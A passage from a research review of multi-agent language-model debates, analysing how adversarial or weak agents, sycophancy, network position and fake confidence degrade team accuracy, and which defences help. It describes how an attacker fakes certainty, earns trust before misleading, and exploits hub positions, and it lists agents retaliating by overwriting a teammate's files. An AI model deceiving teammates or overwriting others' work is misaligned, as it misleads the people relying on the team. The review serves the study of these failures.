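The quality of the adversary's arguments made some difference. In one test on TruthfulQA, the adversary wrote several arguments and used the one that a separate model rated most convincing. The drop in accuracy grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points became a loss of 5.0. However, agreement with the GPT-3.5 adversary rose by 30.0 points, compared with 40.1 before, so the two measures give conflicting evidence about whether it had become more persuasive. Warning the honest agents that someone might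 try to mislead them helped with most models but not all.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues report very similar results in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). One persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings did not reliably protect the group. They also found that letting the adversary look up documents can make its flawed arguments more credible, even when the search results are poor. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the adversary background text in earlier experiments, it did slightly more damage with GPT-4o and slightly less with GPT-3.5.

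### The adversary's own vote

An adversary can damage the group without persuading anyone, because it takes up a vote that an honest agent could have used. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among three honest agents is right when at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If one agent always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which has probability p². With p = 0.8, the group's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64%. That is a loss of 25.6 points before anyone has changed an answer. (The sums are different with several adversaries, or if the group weights votes by credibility.)

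The table above excludes this loss because the adversary already votes in the first round. This may be why the largest drop in the table is 29.6 points, while Amayuelas and colleagues report total damage of up to almost 40%.

The formula probably overstates the loss because agents that share a model tend to get the same questions right. On TruthfulQA, the two honest GPT-3.5 agents got 56% and 55% of their first answers right. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right on only 31% of the questions, but the first vote was right on 47%.

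### Honest but weaker participants

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied debates in which every agent was honest but some ran on weaker models. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in groups of three, with two rounds of debate after the first answers. The tasks were common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), MMLU and school mathematics (GSM8K).

They report the accuracy of the vote before and after the debate, which lets readers separate the effect of a weak agent's vote from the effect of its arguments. The table compares a group of three Llama agents with a group in which Mistral, the weakest of the models, replaces one of them.

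| Task | Three Llama: first vote | Three Llama: after debate | Two Llama, one Mistral: first vote | Two Llama, one Mistral: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 63.0% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| MMLU | 61.6% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 84.2% | 82.6% | 75.8% |

On MMLU, using Mistral as the third agent lowered the final accuracy by 14.2 points. The first vote, before any debate, was already 9.8 points less accurate, and the debate added 4.4 points to the loss. The first vote accounted for 4.8 points and the debate for 3.6 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 5.0 and 3.4 on GSM8K. More than half of the loss on each task therefore came from the weak agent's vote before the debate. The standard errors of these accuracies are between 1.5 and 3.9 points, so the debate's share is uncertain on any one task, although the debate added to the measured loss on all three.

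The three Llama agents also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points when they debated each other without a weaker model. Across ten groups and three tasks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because an agent that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. GPT-4o-mini alone gets 82.6% of the MMLU questions right, almost five times as many as it gets wrong. It could abandon more right answers than it gained even if it were less likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Instructing them to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not help.

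Other experiments also find that honest agents easily abandon correct answers. *SLMJury* (2026) studied debates among three copies of a small Qwen model. When the copies initially disagreed, wrong arguments swayed the one that was right in 35% to 40% of cases. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models by telling them that several peers unanimously supported a different, wrong answer. On average, the models gave up their right answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions without answer options.

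An honest agent can also be as stubborn as the adversary that Amayuelas and colleagues instructed to hold its position. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three agents that diagnosed plant diseases from photographs. The Grok 4.20 agent changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate. Yet the Qwen-VL agent cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when it changed its own verdict. That count is only a rough guide to Grok's influence, because models are unreliable at identifying what influenced them.

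### Changes of mind that need no teammate

An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks it to reconsider. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents' first answers differed. They asked each agent to answer again under three conditions: seeing nothing from the other agents, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

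Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they saw nothing from the other agents, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning. If the experimenters had run only an ordinary debate, they could easily have attributed all of the 50.6% to influence. The agents disagreed on these questions from the start, so the rates would be lower on easier ones. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. In a test on a different set of questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when told to reconsider and 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again.

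To isolate deference, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answers when asked to reconsider alone. Of these, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when they saw the others' answers without any reasoning. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. So deference corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong in this group, where no agent was trying to mislead the others.

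Debate did not make the group more accurate, however. Over all 4,900 questions in the study, the majority vote was right on 77.35% both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read each other's reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar result. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with two of three models, but also increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer.

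Hao and colleagues also tested how much more often agents adopt a wrong answer when it comes with an argument. They showed an agent one teammate's wrong answer, either alone or with plausible reasoning. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases without reasoning and 87.0% with it. The rates were 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are not typical of debates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. But the increases of 17 to 31 percentage points suggest that plausible reasoning makes a wrong answer more persuasive. A mistaken honest agent can supply such reasoning as well as an adversary can.

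*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade. They are also much more persuasive when the other agents can read that reasoning, so better models could make both the honest agents and the adversary stronger.

### Sycophancy and majority pressure

Agents may defer to one another because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using debates between agents running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A separate model read the transcripts and scored each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (echoing the others). On CommonsenseQA, the score correlated strongly (0.902) with how often agents abandoned correct answers during disagreements.

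This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. An agent that drops its answer for a teammate's will tend to get a high sycophancy score. In a more direct test, Yao and colleagues gave the agents instructions at eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that disagrees freely to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. If sycophancy caused most of the errors, these instructions should have changed accuracy a great deal. With two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed between 81.98% and 83.87% over all 45 combinations. It ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% when one agent ran on each model. The lowest score for the two Qwen agents came from a pair of peacemakers, so the effect is in the expected direction but small.

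Yao and colleagues also compared voting with a judge. In debates between one Qwen agent and one Llama agent, adding a judge raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 81.00% to 86.49%. Two agents that disagree can't produce a majority, so some of this gain may come simply from breaking ties. In most groups of three agents, the judge improved accuracy by less than two points on either dataset.

When a judge decides the outcome, an adversary has no vote and can do damage only through persuasion. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tests this in a single exchange. One agent calmly states a true answer, another argues confidently for a false one, and a judge running on the same model chooses between them. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary, the judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters).

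In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to study majority pressure. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents first assign a role to every character, then debate the characters one at a time.

An agent that started in a majority that had the right role ended with the right role over 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected the role in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses independent correction.

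But by their definition, an agent in the wrong majority had itself chosen the wrong role. The low rates therefore show that agents rarely correct a mistake their teammates share, not that they give up right answers under pressure. Among agents in the minority, Wu and colleagues found that those with the right role kept it more readily than those with the wrong role corrected it. This looks more like attachment to a first answer than deference to the majority.

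Debate also helped in these puzzles. On those with four characters, the share that groups solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. Some of the gain may come from working through the characters one by one, which an agent could also do alone. Still, the other experiments do not show that reading teammates' answers usually does harm.

### How much of the damage needs an adversary

The best evidence comes from experiments that vary one agent and keep the others the same. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran five-round debates on hard mathematics problems. Two honest agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The third agent was another honest Llama, an honest GPT-OSS-120B, or a GPT-OSS-120B instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

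| Third agent | Answers changed after the first exchange | Share of changes that ended wrong | Changes that ended wrong, as a share of all answers | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 42% |
| Honest GPT-OSS | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Adversarial GPT-OSS | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues focus on the share of changes that ended wrong. That share is only 0.9 percentage points higher with the adversary than with a third Llama, but 54.8 points higher than with an honest GPT-OSS. They conclude that the adversary does harm mainly by removing the benefit of a good teammate.

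The other columns show that the adversary also did a lot of direct harm. Agents changed their answers much more often when it was present, so changes that ended in a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all answers. By the end of the debate, the honest agents were 49 points less accurate with the adversarial GPT-OSS than with the honest one. Replacing the honest GPT-OSS with a third Llama accounts for 29 points of this gap, and replacing that Llama with the adversary accounts for the other 20.

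Nilayam and colleagues also tested adversaries that ran on the same model as the honest agents. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer to a question that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first.

| Honest agents' model and task | No adversary | One adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% |
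| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% |

With GPT-4.1, the adversary appears to explain almost none of the lost answers in mathematics and almost all of them in science. The comparison slightly understates the adversary's effect, because groups without an adversary have three honest agents that could make a mistake, while groups with one have only two. If GPT-4.1 agents made mistakes independently, the 8.7% for three agents would correspond to about 6% for two, so the adversary probably did some harm in mathematics too.

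The share of the damage attributable to the adversary therefore varies with the model and the task, because it depends on how often the agents would have abandoned right answers anyway. In all these experiments, each question also starts a new debate, so the agents can't use past tasks to learn whom to trust.

### A baseline with an empty seat

Nilayam and colleagues use groups of three agents. To find out how an adversary affects the other two, an experimenter also needs to run the debate with only those two.

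Suppose two honest agents, A and B, answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. A third seat holds an honest agent, an adversary that always gives the wrong answer, or nobody. In all three cases, A and B are initially both right on 70 questions, split on 20, and both wrong on 10. The agents then read each other's answers and vote again. A coin toss settles ties.

| Third seat | First vote right | A and B both right after reading | Second vote right |
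|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 84 | 80 | 86 |
| Empty | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Adversary | 70 | 50 | 50 |

When only A and B vote, the first vote is correct on the 70 questions that both answer correctly and on half of the 20 on which they split. When the adversary also votes, it is correct only on those 70, because the adversary's vote gives the wrong answer a majority on every split.

The second vote is right on 36 fewer questions with the adversary than with the honest agent. To separate the causes, take the second answers that A and B gave when the seat was empty and add a wrong vote that neither of them had read. The group would then be right on 76 questions. The loss of 36 has three parts:

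- 86 − 80 = 6 from the absence of an honest agent
- 80 − 76 = 4 from the adversary's own wrong vote
- 76 − 50 = 26 from its influence on A and B

The first two together measure the effect of losing the honest agent's vote, including whatever its arguments would have added, and the last measures the effect of the adversary changing the other agents' votes. Some of the 26 are answers that A and B would otherwise have corrected. A and B both started with the right answer on 70 questions. They both kept it on 66 of these with the seat empty and on 46 with the adversary, a difference of 20. They also came to agree on the right answer to 10 other questions with the seat empty but only 4 with the adversary, which accounts for the remaining 6.

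Amayuelas and colleagues' measure would give a loss of 20 here, the drop from the first vote to the second with the adversary present. It would not count the lost vote or the corrections that no longer happened. Comparing only with an honest agent would give 36, but this figure depends on how good the honest agent is. If a better one had raised the second vote to 95, the loss would be 45, though the adversary behaved the same way. An engineer worried that someone might take over a trusted agent needs the comparison with an honest agent. A researcher who wants to know how A and B respond to an adversary needs the 26, which requires a run with the seat left empty.

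Removing an agent is also an imperfect baseline, because it changes the size of the group. A dissenting agent faces one opponent in a group of two but may face a majority in a group of three. Yao and colleagues looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, groups of two Qwen agents failed to agree on the right answer in 81.7% of these cases, and groups of three failed in 43.4%. Part of the difference arises because two of the three agents may have been right from the start, but the difference still shows that results from groups of different sizes are hard to compare.

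Replacing an agent with one that contributes nothing useful would keep the debate the same size, but even text with no relevant content can influence the other agents. Hao and colleagues replaced a bare assertion that a wrong answer was correct with generic text that did not address the problem. With the generic text, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 13.4 percentage points more often, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 12.0 points less often.

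## How an agent's position and the size of the team change the damage

Most of the debates above involved three agents that all read one another. In a larger team, some agents reach every teammate and others reach only one, so the harm a bad agent does can depend on its position and on how many good agents surround it. Huang and colleagues compared linear, flat and hierarchical systems, but could not isolate the effect of position because the systems also differed in their roles and software. Other experiments move a bad agent within one network, or change the number of agents and links.

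### Generals and traitors

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals, some of them traitors, who surround an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the others, and all the loyal generals must follow the same order. If the commander is loyal, they must follow the order the commander sent.

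Loyal generals can reach agreement through oral messages, whose content the sender fully controls, if and only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A team needs at least 3m + 1 generals to withstand m traitors, so a team of seven can withstand two traitors but not three.

The case of three generals shows why. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A has to attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so A has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, B has to follow the order to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore always make two loyal lieutenants act differently. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, the limit disappears,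 because B can no longer invent an order from the commander.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* also covers networks with missing links, where its method for oral messages needs every general to have at least 3m neighbours to tolerate m traitors. In a star network, the outer agents (the leaves) communicate only with a central agent (the hub). Each leaf therefore has one neighbour, so the method doesn't protect a star against even one traitor.

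### Agreement without a right answer

In the Byzantine generals problem, an order is right only because the commander sent it, so the generals can't judge it by its content. A language-model agent with a mathematics question can check a teammate's reasoning or work out the answer alone, so it can be right however many of its teammates are traitors. A team that answers questions correctly with more than a third of its agents corrupted doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is solving a different problem.

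Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave language models a task closer to the generals'. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the honest agents had to agree on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. No number was better than any other. Without adversaries, an ordinary program could do this in one round by having everyone adopt the smallest number. The Qwen3 agents, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs.

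Success fell from 46.6% for teams of four agents to 33.3% for teams of sixteen. Merely mentioning that adversaries might exist lowered the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When real adversaries joined eight honest agents, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the team to an invalid number. These adversaries were weaker than the traitors in the theorem because they had to send everyone the same message.

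### Six weak agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested networks of seven question-answering agents in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Conventional agents, which gave fixed responses, withstood two malicious agents in most networks and three when every agent was linked to every other. With more malicious agents, the team got every question wrong. Language-model agents still performed well on some tasks when six of the seven were malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such teams often exceed the classical limit on how many malicious agents a network can tolerate.

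The table shows how many of ten questions the language-model teams answered correctly, with one honest agent and six malicious ones.

| Network | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 2 |
| Tree | 7 | 3 |
| Random links | 8 | 3 |
| Layers | 7 | 9 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 9 | 8 |
| Star, malicious hub | 8 | 1 |
| Star, honest hub | 9 | 9 |

The "malicious" agents had the same instructions to be helpful as the honest agent, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. They ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The mathematics questions were school word problems, chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong, but 63% to 71% of the seven agents' first answers were still right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six malicious agents were right at least 57% of the time. A simple vote would therefore often have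 given the right answer without any agent resisting an error.

The comparison with conventional agents is also unfair, because a malicious conventional agent always gave a wrong answer. The fully linked network of seven agents withstood three malicious ones, although the classical limit is two. The three sent everyone the same wrong answer, so the four honest agents could outvote them. The theorem behind the limit allows malicious agents to tell each honest agent something different.

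The safety questions were harder, and only 23% to 34% of first answers were right. They were harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. All six other agents read the hub's output, while only the hub reads a leaf's. The team got nine of the ten questions right when the honest agent was at the hub and one when it was on a leaf. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with ten questions, though most of the smaller differences in the table could be.

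### False confidence

Zheng and colleagues then proposed weighting answers by confidence. Agents adopt the answers of neighbours that are more confident than they are, and the team chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, a small classifier estimates confidence from a model's internal states. They tested this version on new questions that only the honest agent initially answered correctly, and the team's final answer was right every time in every network.

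The number of individual agents that ended up with the correct answer still depended on how the agents were linked. It was seven in the fully linked network and in the star with an honest hub, four in the tree, three in the chain, and two in the star with the honest agent on a leaf. These counts match the honest agent plus its direct neighbours, so the correct answer apparently spread only one link.

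In the other version, agents state their own confidence, which an adversary can fake. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They distinguish a faulty agent, which follows the rules of the exchange but makes mistakes, from an adversarial agent, which breaks the rules, for example by deliberately sending wrong answers or telling different neighbours different things. A faulty agent may recover when teammates correct it. By this definition, Zheng and colleagues' malicious agents were all faulty rather than adversarial.

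Lee and colleagues built teams of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that sent wrong answers with a confidence of 1. Confidence weighting had worked in teams with six weak agents out of seven, but with this one adversary the strong agents' accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%, depending on the network. In another test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on competition problems, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

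In their alternative, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of the answers it scores below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of faulty or adversarial neighbours that any reliable agent may have. The network must also have enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. This prevents the team from splitting into isolated groups when every agent discards F messages.

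With this method, the strong agents ended at 77% to 80% on the hard problems, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 93%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures only that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If the agent scores answers badly, it can still keep wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tested teams of seven and nine agents, with only one kind of adversary, which reused answers from a weak model.

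### Random failures

Agents can also fail without anyone attacking them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied teams in which each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer in each round. The agents discuss a question for three rounds and then vote. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at failure rate p, its resilience is

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

Resilience is a team's average accuracy over all failure rates, divided by its accuracy without failures, F(0). Suppose a team's accuracy is 80% without failures and 78%, 72%, 60%, 40% and 10% as the failure rate p rises from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Its resilience is about 0.74. Because the measure divides by F(0), a team that always guesses would score 1, higher than any team in the experiments.

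In tests on 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. The gains were small in networks produced by ResMAS, an automatic design system. With two links per agent, going from 10 to 20 agents raised resilience from 0.807 to 0.856 on hard mathematics, from 0.808 to 0.849 on questions from many disciplines, and from 0.822 to 0.823 on chess moves. Going from two to three links per agent lowered resilience slightly in six of nine cases.

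Larger teams cope well with random failures because random answers scatter. Suppose ten agents vote on a question with ten options, and six of the agents fail and answer at random. Those six votes will usually spread over several options, so the four sound agents will almost always win if they agree. If six adversaries all chose the same wrong answer, they would win every time. This may be why Amayuelas and colleagues found that larger groups lost about as much accuracy to a persuasive adversary as smaller ones.

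ResMAS tends to give every agent the same number of links. A competing method, G-Designer, concentrated the links on one agent and scored 0.490 on mathematics with ten agents and ten links, compared with 0.813 for ResMAS. But ResMAS also rewrote the agents' instructions to make them wary of misleading answers, and G-Designer did not, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the network's shape.

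### A stubborn agent

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe the spread of an adversary's answer with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups. Agent i's belief after round t, written b_i(t), is the probability it gives to each possible answer. It updates as follows:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

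Here s_i is the agent's initial belief and γ_i is its attachment to that belief. A share α_i of the remaining weight goes to its current belief and the rest to its neighbours' beliefs. The trust agent i places in neighbour j is w_ij, and these weights add up to 1. A completely stubborn agent has γ_i = 1 and never updates.

Suppose two ordinary agents are certain of the right answer, and a stubborn third agent is certain of a wrong one. The ordinary agents have γ = 0 and α = 0.5, and trust both teammates equally. In each round, an ordinary agent gives half the weight to its own belief, a quarter to the other ordinary agent's and a quarter to the stubborn agent's. Its belief in the right answer falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56 and 0.42, and approaches 0. One stubborn agent will eventually bring any connected group of such agents to its answer, however large the group, though a larger group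 takes longer.

If the ordinary agents instead have γ = 0.2, their belief b settles where

b = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × b

which gives b = 0.5. A modest attachment to their first answer therefore stops them halfway.

The table shows the effect of position in a team of six, where one agent is stubborn and the other five are ordinary agents with the same values as before (γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5) that trust all their neighbours equally. It lists the ordinary agents' average final belief in the stubborn agent's wrong answer next to the success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in real six-agent teams.

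| Stubborn agent's position | Belief in the wrong answer (worked example) | Attack success (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 65% |
| Fully linked network | 0.29 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.15 | 24% |

The columns measure different things, so only the order can be compared. Abedini and colleagues prove that the attacker's influence on the team's average opinion follows this order in any team of three or more, provided the attacker's neighbours trust it as much in the fully linked network as they do when it is at the leaf.

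The model also predicts that extra agents help in the fully linked network, where going from four agents to eight lowers belief in the wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.22. When the attacker is at the hub, that belief stays at 0.67 for any team size, because the other agents receive messages only from the attacker. In the experiments, larger teams generally resisted better but could not fully overcome a hub attacker's advantage. Orchestrators are usually at the hub, which makes them the most dangerous agents to corrupt as well as the most damaging to remove.

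The attack success rates were measured on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which answered common-sense questions and chose the right software tool for a task. The success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that every honest agent got right without an attacker. An attacker at the hub also prevents the honest agents from reading one another's messages, so its success rate reflects both persuasion and the loss of those messages. Adding links between the leaves while keeping the attacker at the hub would show how much that loss matters.

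The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the first seven rounds of discussion and predicted the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, however, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) also compared an adversary at the hub of a star network with one at a leaf. Four agents played a game in which each earned 10 points if all cooperated. If any agent defected, defectors earned 3 and cooperators earned nothing. The adversary always promised to cooperate and then defected. The other agents cooperated 50% of the time when everyone saw all messages, 28% in the star with the adversary at a leaf, and 13% with it at the hub.

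El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star makes the adversary's damage worse. However, agents in a star cooperated only 24% of the time even without an adversary, so an adversary on a leaf had no visible extra effect. Much of the drop in cooperation came from telling the agents that they could see only some of the messages. Cooperation in the star without an adversary was 88% when the experimenters restricted the messages without telling the agents and also left the number of players out of the instructions.

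Cooperating earned nothing once an adversary was present, so lower cooperation did no harm. Measured by the other agents' scores, the adversary did the least damage at the hub. The other agents averaged 2.6 points per round with the adversary there, 2.2 with it on a leaf, and 1.5 when every agent saw everything.

### Credibility scores

An attacker on a leaf or in a fully linked network needs its neighbours' trust, so a team can defend itself by lowering the weight it gives to unreliable agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, base this weight on past performance. Each agent starts with a score such as 0.5. After every question, the system updates it:

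new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one, and η is the learning rate. The contribution is the agent's share in producing the answer, which a separate language model usually estimates from the transcript. With η = 0.1, the score of an agent that contributed half of a completely wrong answer would drop from 0.5 to 0.475. A coordinator receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

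The main experiments used five agents, three of them adversarial. With Qwen2.5 agents and six random links per question, the scores raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. Other changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. But on the same mathematics questions, a simple majority vote did better than the scores, even when most agents were adversarial. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, so their votes did less harm than intended.

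On multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed within about two points of 31% with one to four adversaries. The system apparently gained little from the extra honest agents, since four should do better than one and guessing among four options would give 25%. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead present the result as stability.

The method also depends heavily on the model that assigns credit. Using a small Llama model instead of GPT-4o mini to assign credit lowered the Qwen2.5 team's mathematics accuracy by 54%. If a model that assigns credit reliably is much better than the agents, it may be simpler to have that model answer the questions.

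A track record is harder to fake than a statement of confidence, but an adversary can still build one. Abedini and colleagues based trust scores on ten warm-up questions with known answers, which lowered attack success with GPT-5 mini from 19% without trust scores to 2%. However, an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly before misleading its teammates succeeded 83% of the time. Updating trust on a random fifth of the later questions reduced this to 35%, still higher than without trust scores.

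### Links carry corrections and errors

The Friedkin–Johnsen formula contains no term for whether a belief is true. In the three-agent example, suppose the stubborn agent is right and the two ordinary agents start out wrong. With γ = 0, the ordinary agents fully accept the right answer. With γ = 0.2, they stop at a belief of 0.5. The attachment that protects them from a stubborn agent that is wrong therefore hinders them just as much when the stubborn agent is right. Removing links has a similar drawback, since an agent that no adversary can reach can't be corrected by others either.

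Experiments that vary the number of links between agents find that adding links can help or hurt. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents, three of them adversaries, on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy levelled off at six of the ten possible links and fell beyond seven. The researchers suggest that the agents had too much to read, though the extra links also let the adversaries' messages reach more agents.

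In Lee and colleagues' experiments, when agents trusted each other's stated confidence, average final accuracy on a sample of commonsense questions was 37% in a network with some links missing and 14% in a fully linked one. The extra links apparently spread the adversary's answer further. When each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself, the figures were 67% and 70%. Extra links are therefore much less dangerous when agents can recognise a wrong answer, which designers cannot ensure through their choice of network alone.

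## How the remaining agents change their behaviour

To learn how the remaining agents responded to an intervention, researchers have to follow each agent's choices, because the team's score does not show them. *MAS-FIRE*, by Jia and colleagues, measures whether a team noticed a fault and recovered from it, but not how.

The table lists five ways the coder could respond if the planner in the programming team starts sending bad plans, with the conditions that seem to trigger each response in experiments.

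| Response | What the coder does | What seems to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Codes from the bad plan as from any other | Nothing in its context reveals the fault, or the model follows a fixed habit |
| Compensating | Writes a plan of its own | A visible gap in the team's work |
| Checking more | Compares each plan with the request before using it | Errors it remembers, especially several in a row |
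| Deferring | Objects, then accepts the plan | A plausible justification |
| Retaliating | Overwrites the planner's files | Repeated refusal to correct an error, and the power to act |

The last trigger has the least evidence. Agents also respond in other ways, such as giving up on the task or persuading the culprit to change.

### A teammate that never answers

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven working language models and a broken one into a group chat to plan a project, usually a food-delivery app. Each model's instructions gave only its own name and the names of the others. The broken model was DeepSeek R1. Its hosting company had withdrawn it, so every request to it returned a withdrawal notice, which the software posted to the whole group.

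Across 208 runs in 12 versions of the experiment, El Kandoussi found 166 "compensation events", messages in which an agent responded to the failure. Two other language models labelled these messages, and a message counted only if both labelled it. In some, an agent only noted that the model was absent. In others, an agent took over one of the absent model's tasks or redistributed them among the group.

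In the baseline version, agents visibly responded to the failure in 6 of the 21 runs, although the software had announced it to all of them. Those six runs contained 13 events. Agents noted the absence in eight of these events, took over a task in two and redistributed tasks in three, so at most five runs contained any compensation.

Three versions produced no events. In one, all the agents were working models, and in another, each agent worked alone, so neither version had a missing teammate to respond to. In the third, the agents' instructions were left empty. El Kandoussi attributes the third result to the agents not knowing about their peers, but a version that omitted only the list of teammates did produce events.

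The rate also varied widely among the other versions. It was 0.6 events per run in the baseline, 2.4 when the agents went by their real model names, and 3.5 when El Kandoussi shuffled the order of the agents. The last two accounted for about three-quarters of all the events. The failure was the same in all three, so compensation seems to depend heavily on incidental features of the chat. Part of the rise with real names may be a counting error. A human check showed that the labelling models had mistaken messages addressed to everyone for compensation, and the filter meant to remove these messages kept any that mentioned DeepSeek by name.

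The failure was very easy to notice here because it was announced, whereas agents in an ordinary removal experiment have to infer that something is missing. On the other hand, DeepSeek had never worked, so the others had not come to rely on it and it left no unfinished work. El Kandoussi concludes that such groups have "a degree of built-in fault tolerance", but did not measure the quality of their plans, so it is unclear whether the other agents' compensation made up for DeepSeek's absence at all.

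### Making up for a shortfall

In games with numerical choices, researchers can measure compensation exactly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-round game for six players who start with 40 units each. Every round, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. The pool must reach 120 units, an equal share of 20 per player, or a disaster may destroy everything the players kept.

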